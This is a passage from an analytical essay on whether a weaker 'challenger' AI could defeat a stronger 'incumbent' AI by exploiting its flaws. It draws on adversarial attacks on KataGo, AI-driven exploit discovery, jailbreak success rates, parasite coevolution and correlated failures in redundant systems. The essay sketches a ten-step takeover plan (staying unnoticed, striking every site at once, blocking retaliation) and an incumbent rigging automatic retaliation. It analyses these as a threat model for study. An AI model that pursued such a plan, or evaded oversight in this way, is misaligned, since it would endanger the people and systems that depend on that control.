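| Retrained cyclic attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096) |
| Retrained cyclic attack | KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096) |
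| Ninth adversary | KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% | 59% (4,096) |
| Attack that leaves stones in atari | KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512) |
| Retrained cyclic attack | Transformer program | 2,632 | 409 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The three attacks on KataGo that used the least computation (0.13%, 5% and 6% of the amount used to train their target) all failed when KataGo searched deeply. Those that still worked used between 9% and 26%. An attacker who starts from someone else's adversary can use much less. For example, the new computation for the attack on the May 2024 network was only 0.7% of the amount used to train that network.

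The ratio depends heavily on the target. It was 467% for the transformer, which had trained for only 563 GPU-days, about a quarter of what the original cyclic adversary had already used against KataGo.

Gleave and colleagues say in a summary of the cyclic attack that the adversary won 94% of games using 8% of KataGo's training computation. These figures are for an earlier version of the adversary. Wang and colleagues report that, against KataGo at 4,096 visits with the passing rule, it won 65% of games after using 750 GPU-days (4.7% of KataGo's training computation) and 94% after 1,206 (7.6%). The final version used nearly twice as much computation as the 94% version but won only slightly more often at that setting (95.7%). Much of the extra computation went into training against KataGo at higher search settings.

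The 14% may be too high, because Wang and colleagues divided by 15,881 GPU-days, which they consider a minimum for KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* accounts better for how deeply KataGo searched in its later training and estimates 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the ratio to 10%.

The 26% figure, however, may be too low. The researchers counted training the earlier adversaries as part of building the repaired program, because it could not have learned its defences without them. Counting only KataGo's own training would raise the ratio to about 33%.

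Most of an attacker's computation goes into running the system it attacks. The cyclic adversary trained on about 1 million games, less than 2% of the 57 million that KataGo had trained on. But its training still used 14% as much computation as KataGo's, because KataGo searched deeply in many of the adversary's games.

### Discovery and use

Using an exploit can take far less computation than finding it. The adversary's own network is tiny, and the adversary examined only 600 positions per move. Based on Wang and colleagues' measurements of the computation each network uses, KataGo at 4,096 visits does roughly 13 times as much computation per move as the adversary, and at 10 million visits it does over 30,000 times as much.

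A person who has learned the cyclic attack needs almost no resources to use it, but some versions are harder to learn than others. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, tried to copy two of the later attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. One took more than 20 attempts, even though KataGo was examining only 512 positions per move. The other, which uses a larger loop, worked on the third attempt with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

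A challenger would therefore avoid most of the work if people or other AIs had already found and described an exploit. But the incumbent could use the same description to repair the flaw.

### Repair was cheaper than attack

In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train KataGo to resist them. Each adversary took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, and each repair to KataGo took between 8 and 85.

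But the repairs did not steadily increase the compute needed for each new attack. The fourth attack took the most, partly because the researchers used about 420 GPU-days on practice opponents that they later thought unnecessary. The sixth and eighth took only about 300 GPU-days each, but the researchers stopped both early, and the resulting adversaries were weak.

The new computation used to attack KataGo's official networks also fell, from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then 293, while the adversaries' win rate at 4,096 visits rose. The researchers suspect that an overly gradual curriculum and an unlucky choice of strategy slowed the second adversary. The computation an attack needs may therefore depend as much on luck and method as on how robust the target is.

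### Flaws in software

The cost of finding software flaws is usually given in dollars. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones. It gives an average cost of about $152 per task.

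In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the competition's manager, Carney, gives $152 as the cost of each successful submission. This is not the cost of finding a flaw, because a submission could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, including the cost of writing patches.

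The $5,000 does not include the cost of developing the systems. DARPA (2024) offered $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition, and three AI companies each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), won $3 million and says it spent $181 per competition point, which comes to about $40,000 for its full score.

Developers could reuse their systems once they had built them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found another 83 flaws in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026. DARPA had set aside $1.4 million for the programme, so it paid at most about $17,000 per flaw.

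In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the cost of using a single model to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the better estimate of the discovery's cost. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

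Suppose a software engineer costs $200,000 a year. OpenBSD seems certain to have taken more than ten engineer-years to build, because people have worked on it since the 1990s. At that rate, building it cost more than $2 million, and finding the exploit cost less than 1% as much. This excludes the cost of training Mythos Preview, which was one of the most capable models in the world at the time.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

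Crashing a machine is much less useful to an attacker than controlling it. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely. Linux's several layers of defence kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack, even after several thousand scans. Mythos Preview did write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, often by combining two to four flaws.

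The attacker's ability matters a lot at this stage. When Carlini and colleagues had Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. A challenger that is weaker overall might find flaws in an incumbent's software but, like Opus 4.6, rarely manage to exploit them.

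Market prices also reflect the difference between a flaw and a working exploit. Companies pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reports of flaws in their software. Brokers pay millions for complete exploits against modern phones and browsers, and prices have risen as these targets have become harder to break into. These prices don't measure only the cost of finding an exploit, because buyers are also paying for exploits that work reliably, stay hidden and aren't available to anyone else.

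In Go, repairs took less time and fewer resources than attacks. But the Mythos Preview project found potential flaws far faster than developers fixed them, and by April 2026 they had fully patched fewer than 1%. This was partly because people had to check each serious report before passing it on. An AI incumbent might avoid this delay by checking and patching its own software. The systems in DARPA's final submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, although they repaired only 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found.

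### Language models

The effort needed to break a language model's safeguards ranges from a few messages to a major training run. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts per success on average. In the public prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, that was about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. The average participant made nearly 600 attempts, so someone who made that many against Opus 4.5 alone could expect about three successes.

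A more reliable attack can cost far more. OpenAI's GPT-Red required a major training run, and Yin and colleagues could not afford to train even their small attacker against GPT-5.6 Sol. As in Go, running a strong victim many times is expensive.

None of these figures is a cost ratio for defeating a model, because a successful jailbreak or prompt injection leaves the model running.

### What the ratios leave out

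The published Go figures come from attacks that worked. A team that tried to beat a strong program and gave up would probably not have published how much compute it used. Even the successful teams had failures that the ratios leave out. In one run, the researchers started an adversary from a copy of KataGo's network, and it made no progress in 50 million training steps. The figure given for the first attack in the nine-round experiment is 238 GPU-days, but the researchers used 703. The lower number is their estimate of what the run would have needed with better settings.

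The amount of compute a search will need is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deep search. The adversary that left stones in atari stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days, and the researchers could not tell whether it had stalled permanently or was about to improve just as suddenly. A challenger could run out of resources without learning whether it had been close to finding an exploit.

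GPU-days don't measure human work either. While training the gift adversary, the researchers noticed it dragging games out to the move limit. They worried that it was using the limit to get games scored while it was temporarily ahead, so they began counting such games as losses. When 22% of games still reached the limit, they increased the penalty until none did. A challenger would have to notice and correct problems like this itself.

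The attackers also had free access to KataGo's code, training method and old networks. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's improvements made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier programs, and the attackers used the same improvements to train their adversary. An attacker who had to develop these methods, or steal a copy of the victim, would have spent much more.

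Software researchers can also check many of their findings automatically. A standard tool detects when a program misuses memory, and all 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 reported in an earlier test were real. A challenger might have no comparable way to confirm that an exploit would work against an incumbent.

### A challenger with 5% of the computing power

Suppose an incumbent could repeat its entire training in 100 days if it used all its computing power, and a challenger has 5% as much. An exploit with cost ratio r then takes the challenger

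100 × r / 0.05 days

to find. Suppose also that the incumbent discovers and repairs each exploit as soon as the challenger has found it, and that each repair doubles the cost of finding the next one. The nth exploit then costs 2^(n − 1) times as much as the first, and the first n together cost 2^n − 1 times as much.

| Cost ratio of the first exploit | First found | Second found | Third found | Exploits found in two years |
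|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Day 20 | Day 60 | Day 140 | 5 |
| 14% | Day 280 | Day 840 | Day 1,960 | 1 |
| 26% | Day 520 | Day 1,560 | Day 3,640 | 1 |

A challenger with little computing power can find any of these exploits if it has enough time, but before long it can't find new ones as fast as the old ones are repaired. Doubling its computing power would let it find only about one more exploit in the same period.

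The doubling is an assumption, and the compute needed for the Go attacks did not rise that regularly. If it stayed at 14% after every repair, the challenger would find a new exploit every 280 days. The compute needed also rises only if the incumbent learns about the exploits. A challenger that kept its first exploit secret until it was ready to use it would need only the initial amount.

The incumbent could also search for its own flaws. If finding an exploit took 14% as much computation as building the strong system, the incumbent could find one in 70 days using 20% of its computing power, while the challenger would need 280 days. If repairs took as little computation as in the nine-round Go experiment, fixing the flaw would add only about four days.

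But the incumbent might not find the same exploit as the challenger. In the nine-round experiment, three adversaries trained against the final program each learned a different form of the cyclic attack. Even with four times as much computing power for the search, the incumbent could repair several flaws and still miss the one the challenger would use.

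## What does the coevolution of parasites and hosts suggest?

Most parasites are smaller and simpler than their hosts, yet they have kept infecting them for hundreds of millions of years. Hosts evolve resistance, because individuals that resist infection leave more offspring, but then the parasites evolve too. Biologists call this mutual adaptation coevolution. The Go adversaries trained against opponents that did not change, whereas a parasite has to keep up with a host that does.

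### How simple organisms keep up

A parasite can be simple because its host provides most of what it needs to survive. In Tierra, a simulation by the ecologist Tom Ray, small programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for processor time. Parasites evolved there too, as Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) mention in *Digital Red Queen*. These parasites were programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead.

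Parasites also get more chances to improve than their hosts. A bacterium that divides once a day goes through about 9,000 generations in 25 years, roughly one human generation. One infected host can contain billions of bacteria, any of which might carry a useful mutation.

Many parasites specialise. *Pasteuria ramosa* is a bacterium that infects water fleas, which swallow its spores. According to *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring*, the spores have to attach to cells in the water flea's gullet, and whether they can depends on the combination of host and parasite. A single variety of the bacterium rarely infects more than one host species, and the Go adversary was similarly narrow.

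Finally, the two sides may have different amounts to lose. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) argue that a species under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They call this the life-dinner principle, after a fable in which a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Parasites are usually in the rabbit's position. As Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains, a parasite that loses generally dies, while a host that loses generally only has fewer offspring.

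The principle did not always hold in the mathematical models of predators and prey that McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) built for *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes selection as roughly equal on both sides in most host–parasite pairs. The principle probably matters most for parasites that do little harm. It would not help a challenger that set out to destroy the incumbent, because the incumbent's survival would be at stake too.

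### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported a puzzling pattern in the fossil record. Within a group such as mammals or reptiles, a species' chance of dying out did not seem to depend on how long it had already existed. Solé, in *Revisiting Van Valen's Red Queen Hypothesis*, writes the pattern as

N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and δ is the extinction rate. Half the species are gone after (ln 2)/δ million years. If δ is 0.1, that takes about 7 million years, and half of the remaining species disappear in the next 7 million. If adaptation made species steadily safer, the second halving would take longer than the first.

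Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also evolving. When one species improves, life gets harder for its competitors, prey or parasites, and they adapt in turn. Every species has to keep changing, but on average none becomes safer. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

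Other researchers have questioned whether extinction rates are constant. Solé also describes a rival view, called the Court Jester, in which unpredictable changes in the physical environment, such as the climate, drive most evolution and extinction. Solé suggests that the Red Queen may dominate over short periods and the Court Jester over long ones. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) are more sceptical in *Reining in the Red Queen*. In their simple game with three species, all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes.

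The narrower claim that parasites and hosts keep adapting to each other is easier to test, because researchers can sometimes bring together parasites and hosts from different times.

### Water fleas from the mud

Water fleas lay eggs that can lie dormant in mud for decades, and spores of their parasite *Pasteuria* survive there too. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of sediment from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers 2 centimetres thick (*Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, 2007). Each layer covered two to four years, and the deepest was about 29 to 39 years old. The researchers hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below (the past), the same layer, and the layer above (the future).

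Parasites from the same period as the water fleas infected 65% of them on average, compared with 55% for earlier parasites and 57% for later ones. The parasites probably adapted to whichever types of water flea were common at the time. Earlier parasites would not yet have adapted to these water fleas, and later ones would have adapted to their descendants instead.

The effect was modest. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11, but the overall difference was only just statistically significant. The effect was clear in the experiment that used three parasite samples per layer but absent in the one that used a single sample, and the researchers suspect that individual samples vary too much to show it.

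Over the decades, the parasites became no better at infecting the water fleas of their own time, but they became more harmful. They produced more spores and caused a larger drop in the number of offspring their hosts had.

### Bacteria against viruses

A laboratory experiment by Buckling and Rainey (2002) showed a different pattern. They let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve together with a virus that infects it, regularly transferring some of the mixture to fresh food. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues compare the two experiments in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. Viruses from two transfers later (about 14 bacterial generations) infected the bacteria better than contemporary viruses did, and viruses from two transfers earlier infected them less well. Tests over longer intervals also fitted an arms race, in which both sides accumulate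 improvements and later viruses are better at infecting earlier bacteria.

The water fleas and their parasites seem instead to have gone through cycles. When one type of host is common, parasites that can infect it spread. That host then becomes rarer, another type takes its place, and the parasites follow after a delay. In the simplest version of the model that Gandon and colleagues use, with two types on each side, the share of hosts that parasites infect is

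1/2 + aa′ cos(C − 2πD/T)

Here a and a′ measure how far the shares of the host and parasite types swing, T is the length of a cycle, and D is how much later the parasites lived than the hosts. C is the parasites' delay as an angle, where a full cycle is 2π.

Suppose a and a′ are both 0.3 and the parasites are an eighth of a cycle behind the hosts. Contemporary parasites then infect 56% of hosts, while parasites from half a cycle earlier or later infect 44%. If the delay is three-eighths of a cycle, contemporary parasites infect 44% and the others 56%. Contemporary parasites do best only if the delay is less than a quarter of a cycle, so Gandon and colleagues infer that *Pasteuria* was adapting faster than the water fleas could escape. It might have had shorter generations, more genetic variation or stronger selection.

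The nine rounds of attack and repair in Go looked more like the arms race, since KataGo kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds.

An arms race can also end with the host winning. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reviews early experiments, mostly with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The arms races in these experiments lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles of defence and counter-defence before the bacteria evolved resistance that the virus could not overcome. Bacteria reproduce quickly and in huge numbers, so a virus probably has less of an advantage over them than over an animal. In *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016) found that viruses were more likely to die out when food was scarce or the populations were well mixed.

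However, resistance also has drawbacks for the host. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a long experiment in which these drawbacks built up until the bacteria could no longer keep increasing their resistance, and the arms race gave way to cycles. KataGo's repairs also reduced its playing strength somewhat.

### How hosts defend themselves

Long-lived animals can't evolve as fast as their parasites, but many have immune systems that adapt within a lifetime. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient who caught hepatitis C in 1977 and remained infected. In 1990 the patient's blood contained no antibodies that could neutralise the virus from either 1977 or 1990. A year later the patient's antibodies could neutralise the 1990 virus, but still not the 1977 one. The immune system was adapting, but too slowly to get rid of a virus that kept changing.

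Genetic diversity protects a population from parasites. A parasite that specialises in the most common type of host often fails to infect rare types, so the rare types leave more offspring and become more common. This prevents any one type from taking over, which makes a single parasite less likely to infect the whole population.

Parasites may explain why most animals and plants reproduce sexually. *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* points out that asexual populations should grow faster because they produce no males. If every female has two surviving offspring, an asexual population doubles each generation, while a sexual one with equal numbers of males and females stays the same size. But asexual offspring are nearly identical to their mothers, so parasites that have adapted to the mother can infect them too. Sex keeps producing new combinations of genes that parasites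 have not yet adapted to. An incumbent AI that ran as thousands of identical copies would be vulnerable in the same way as an asexual population.

### How often do parasites destroy their hosts?

The parasites and hosts that biologists can study are a biased sample. A parasite that wiped out its only host would have died out with it, probably without leaving a trace. Brockhurst and colleagues list this kind of extinction as one way the relationship can end. It can also end if the host evolves complete resistance or becomes too scarce for the parasite to keep spreading.

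Natural selection also limits the virulence of many parasites, meaning the harm they do to their hosts. Suppose one strain infects two new hosts a day and its host survives for ten days, so it spreads to 20 hosts. A more virulent strain infects four a day but kills its host in three days, so it spreads to only 12. The milder strain takes over, even though it has no short-term advantage.

This restraint disappears if killing the host doesn't stop the parasite from spreading. *Pasteuria* castrates water fleas and has to kill them, because its spores escape only from decaying bodies. Yet the water fleas in the Belgian pond lived alongside it for about three decades, which suggests that a parasite can kill every individual it infects without destroying the population.

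The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which causes a lethal disease in frogs and other amphibians, has wiped out whole species. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* that the disease contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of known amphibians. Ninety of these are extinct in the wild or presumed to be, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. By comparison, white-nose syndrome, a notorious disease of bats, has affected six species.

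The fungus spreads easily, infects many species and stays deadly. It also survives in the environment and in hosts that tolerate it, so it can wipe out one species and persist in others. It probably came from Asia, and trade carried it to amphibians that had not evolved alongside it. No declines are known in Asia, though scientists know less about amphibian populations there. Declines worldwide peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades before anyone identified the disease.

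Most of the affected species have survived so far, but few are recovering. Scheele and colleagues report that only 60 of the 292 survivors with known population trends show signs of recovery, usually small ones. Species with small ranges suffered the worst declines, perhaps because they had no refuge where conditions were bad for the fungus.

The exact numbers are uncertain because many species declined before scientists knew what to test for. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) had earlier warned that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the threatened or extinct species supposedly at risk from it. Where Scheele and colleagues had no diagnosis, they looked for declines that matched the way the disease behaves. Habitat loss, climate change or invasive species made some of the declines worse.

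### Coevolution in computers

Programmers have used simulated parasites to improve their designs. In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. He got better networks by letting the test cases evolve too, as parasites, favoring those that exposed the networks' mistakes. DeepMind similarly used exploiter agents to expose weaknesses in AlphaStar and improve it.

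Kumar and colleagues studied coevolution in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the programs and repeatedly modified them, and the researchers kept the versions that fought best.

They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But the average evolved program could do so against only 28% of them. A program that the model wrote in one go, without evolution, beat just 1.7%. So it was fairly easy to produce a specialist that beat one fixed opponent, but that specialist was usually poor against the others.

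The researchers then evolved a new program in each round against all the winners of earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and one beat 80% of those. Training against up to ten past winners, instead of just the latest, produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among the programs.

An incumbent that remembered every past attack might likewise become harder to exploit in general. But the human-written programs were not written to beat the evolved ones. This experiment, like the tests of AlphaStar's league, therefore can't show how well the finished programs would do against an attacker trained to beat them.

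### What a challenger would have to do differently

The long success of parasites is good evidence that complex organisms never run out of exploitable weaknesses, even when they keep repairing them. It is much weaker evidence that a challenger AI could remove a stronger one by exploiting its weaknesses, because parasites seldom replace their hosts. A tapeworm succeeds by continuing to live in the gut, and it would gain nothing from controlling the rest of the body.

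Parasites can also persist even when most of their attempts fail. If each infection releases a million spores, the parasite persists as long as one in a million starts a new infection. A challenger that risked elimination with every failure might get very few attempts. It could make many copies of itself and accept losing most of them, but the incumbent might learn something about the attack from every failed copy.

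A challenger might not adapt faster than its opponent either. In the nine-round Go experiment, repairing the stronger AI took far less computation than attacking it. An incumbent with most of the world's computing power could probably also run its repairs faster. It might then be the side that adapts faster, as parasites do because of their short generations.

Natural selection has no foresight, so resistance spreads through a population only after the parasite has killed or weakened hosts that lack it. An incumbent AI could plan ahead, by looking for its own flaws before anyone attacked or by trying to stop a challenger from being built. Humans are the one host species that plans against its parasites, with vaccines, drugs and quarantine. This planning has saved a great many lives, but humans have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, and are still vulnerable to hundreds of others.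 An AI might do better if it could redesign itself, which humans can't do with their own bodies.

The chytrid fungus comes closest to what a challenger would need. It reached hosts that had never faced it, could survive without any particular one of them, and spread for years before anyone discovered it. A challenger that prepared out of sight and attacked in an unfamiliar way might have similar advantages. But the fungus has wiped out only about 1% of known amphibian species, mostly vulnerable ones. It also did not have to wipe out any particular species, whereas a challenger has to defeat one specific opponent, which may be among the hardest to defeat.

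## Could one exploit decide a contest against a redundant AI that adapts?

In the cyclic attack on KataGo, capturing one group of stones decided the game. Outside games, victims can often absorb a loss, as Marks and Spencer did. An incumbent running in many places would presumably survive losing one of them, so an exploit that worked once would not be enough to defeat it.

To be decisive, an exploit would have to meet four conditions. It would have to reach every part from which the incumbent could rebuild itself, including backups that aren't running. It would have to do this before the incumbent repaired the flaw or cut off the affected parts. The damage would have to last, because the incumbent would still control a machine that crashed and restarted an hour later. The incumbent would also have to be unable to retaliate. Retaliation may be the hardest to rule out in advance, since an incumbent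 could prepare a response that starts automatically if it stops responding.

### A plan with ten steps

Suppose a challenger has to complete ten steps: find a flaw, turn it into an exploit, check that it works on the current version, get access, stay unnoticed, spread to every site, strike everywhere at once, keep backups from restarting, block retaliation and hold what it has taken. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the plan succeeds 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time. For an even chance, each step would have to succeed about 93% of the time.

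Anyone can abuse this kind of calculation to make a plan look hopeless, by cutting the plan into more steps and leaving each at 90%. Some steps also make later ones easier. A challenger that has spread to every site unnoticed can probably strike everywhere at once, so that step's chance of success might be 98%. And if the challenger could quietly repeat any step that failed, with the same chance as before, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole plan 90% of the time.

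The incumbent also has to complete a chain of steps to recover. It has to notice the attack, identify the flaw, write a repair and get the repair to its surviving parts. If each step has a 90% chance of success, it completes all four about 66% of the time.

The 35% is therefore not an estimate of any real challenger's chances, but it shows that even an exploit as reliable as the cyclic attack could be part of a plan that usually fails.

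### What redundancy is worth

Suppose the incumbent runs in five places, any one of which could rebuild the others, and an attack has a 50% chance of bringing down each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five go down is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each part's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all five use. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.1 and brings down everything. If it doesn't strike, each part still falls separately with probability 0.444, which keeps its total risk at 0.5. All five then fall with probability

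0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444^5 ≈ 0.116

which is nearly four times as high as before.

| Number of parts | All fall, if independent | All fall, if a fifth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

If the parts share a cause of failure, adding more of them can't bring the risk that they all fail together below 10%. The shared cause matters even more when each part is unlikely to fail. If each part fails in only 1% of attacks, five independent parts all fail in one attack in ten billion. If a fifth of that risk is shared, they all fail in about one attack in 500.

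### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to avoid shared flaws by having different people write separate versions of the same program. In N-version programming, these versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

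Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same ones. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places, and that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, an incumbent that tested each of its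 parts separately might remove most of their flaws but keep the flaws they share.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs confused the smallest circle that encloses three points with the circle that passes through all three.

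Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three on 131. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them probably contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which voting could not correct.

An incumbent might do better than these groups, because it might need only one working part to recover, not a majority. But random inputs are a much easier test than an attacker, who would look for the inputs on which every part fails.

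The incumbent would also struggle to confirm that its parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail. If five independent parts each fail 1% of the time, a tester would need about ten billion trials to see all five fail together once.

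### Do different language models fail independently?

An incumbent could try to get independent parts by using models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%, though some extra agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

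Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An incumbent that used the best available model from each developer might therefore get less variety in the models' mistakes than one that used mediocre models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

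n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between 15 small models, after limiting the influence of extreme values. In that test, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

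*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of redundancy. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three or five solutions achieved only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure fell to 24–27%. Changing the programming language or asking for unconventional solutions mattered much less than changing the model.

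The solutions' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which are the kind of unusual input an attacker would look for. But all of these studies measure ordinary mistakes, and two models can both get a question wrong without sharing an exploitable flaw. The small trained attacker that succeeded against several companies' models is more direct evidence that models share such flaws.

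### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, a single faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. It came from CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software has deep access to customers' machines so that it can watch for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company sent out the routine update at 04:09 UTC, and that a bug in its checking software let through the faulty data that caused the crashes.

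Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. It still took television stations off air, disrupted flights and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not restore the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers steps for individual machines, starting with a reboot, preferably on a wired network, so that the machine might download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the failure.

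The update reached its targets very quickly, but the damage did not last, partly because the update was an accident. An attacker with the same access could have tried to erase the machines. Recovery also depended on people who could restart crashed computers in person. An AI whose computers all crashed at once would need people or machines that could restart them without its help.

Differences between systems limited the damage. Mac and Linux computers kept working, and so did Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes. An incumbent could get both protections by running on several kinds of system and keeping some parts disconnected, though disconnected parts would do less useful work.

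The faulty data spread through a channel that CrowdStrike had built to respond quickly to new threats. The company released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and after the failure it promised to do the same with these rapid updates. An AI incumbent would face the same trade-off. A channel that could repair all its copies within minutes could also spread a mistake or an attack to all of them just as fast. Releasing repairs in stages would reduce that risk but leave the last copies vulnerable for longer.

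### Copies and diversity

Thousands of copies of one AI would be an extreme case of a shared flaw, because they would probably all misjudge the same kinds of situation. A more diverse group of AIs could be much less vulnerable. The Go adversary rarely beat programs it had not trained against, even though they had learned in much the same way as KataGo.

Diversity is expensive, however. Shape of Code notes that N independent versions of a program cost around N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions of ordinary software cheap, but training several powerful AIs from scratch would still take a lot of computing power. The incumbent would also have to trust these AIs. An AI with different training might have different goals and become a rival, so the incumbent might prefer exact copies of itself, even though they would share its flaws.

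Training can also make separate systems behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues ran their Core War experiment 96 times, each time from a different starting program. As the programs trained against more past opponents, those from different runs behaved more similarly, although their code stayed just as varied. The effect was weak, and similar behaviour does not prove that programs share a flaw. But if an incumbent hardened several systems against the same attacks, those systems might be less diverse than they seemed.

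### How fast would the incumbent have to react?

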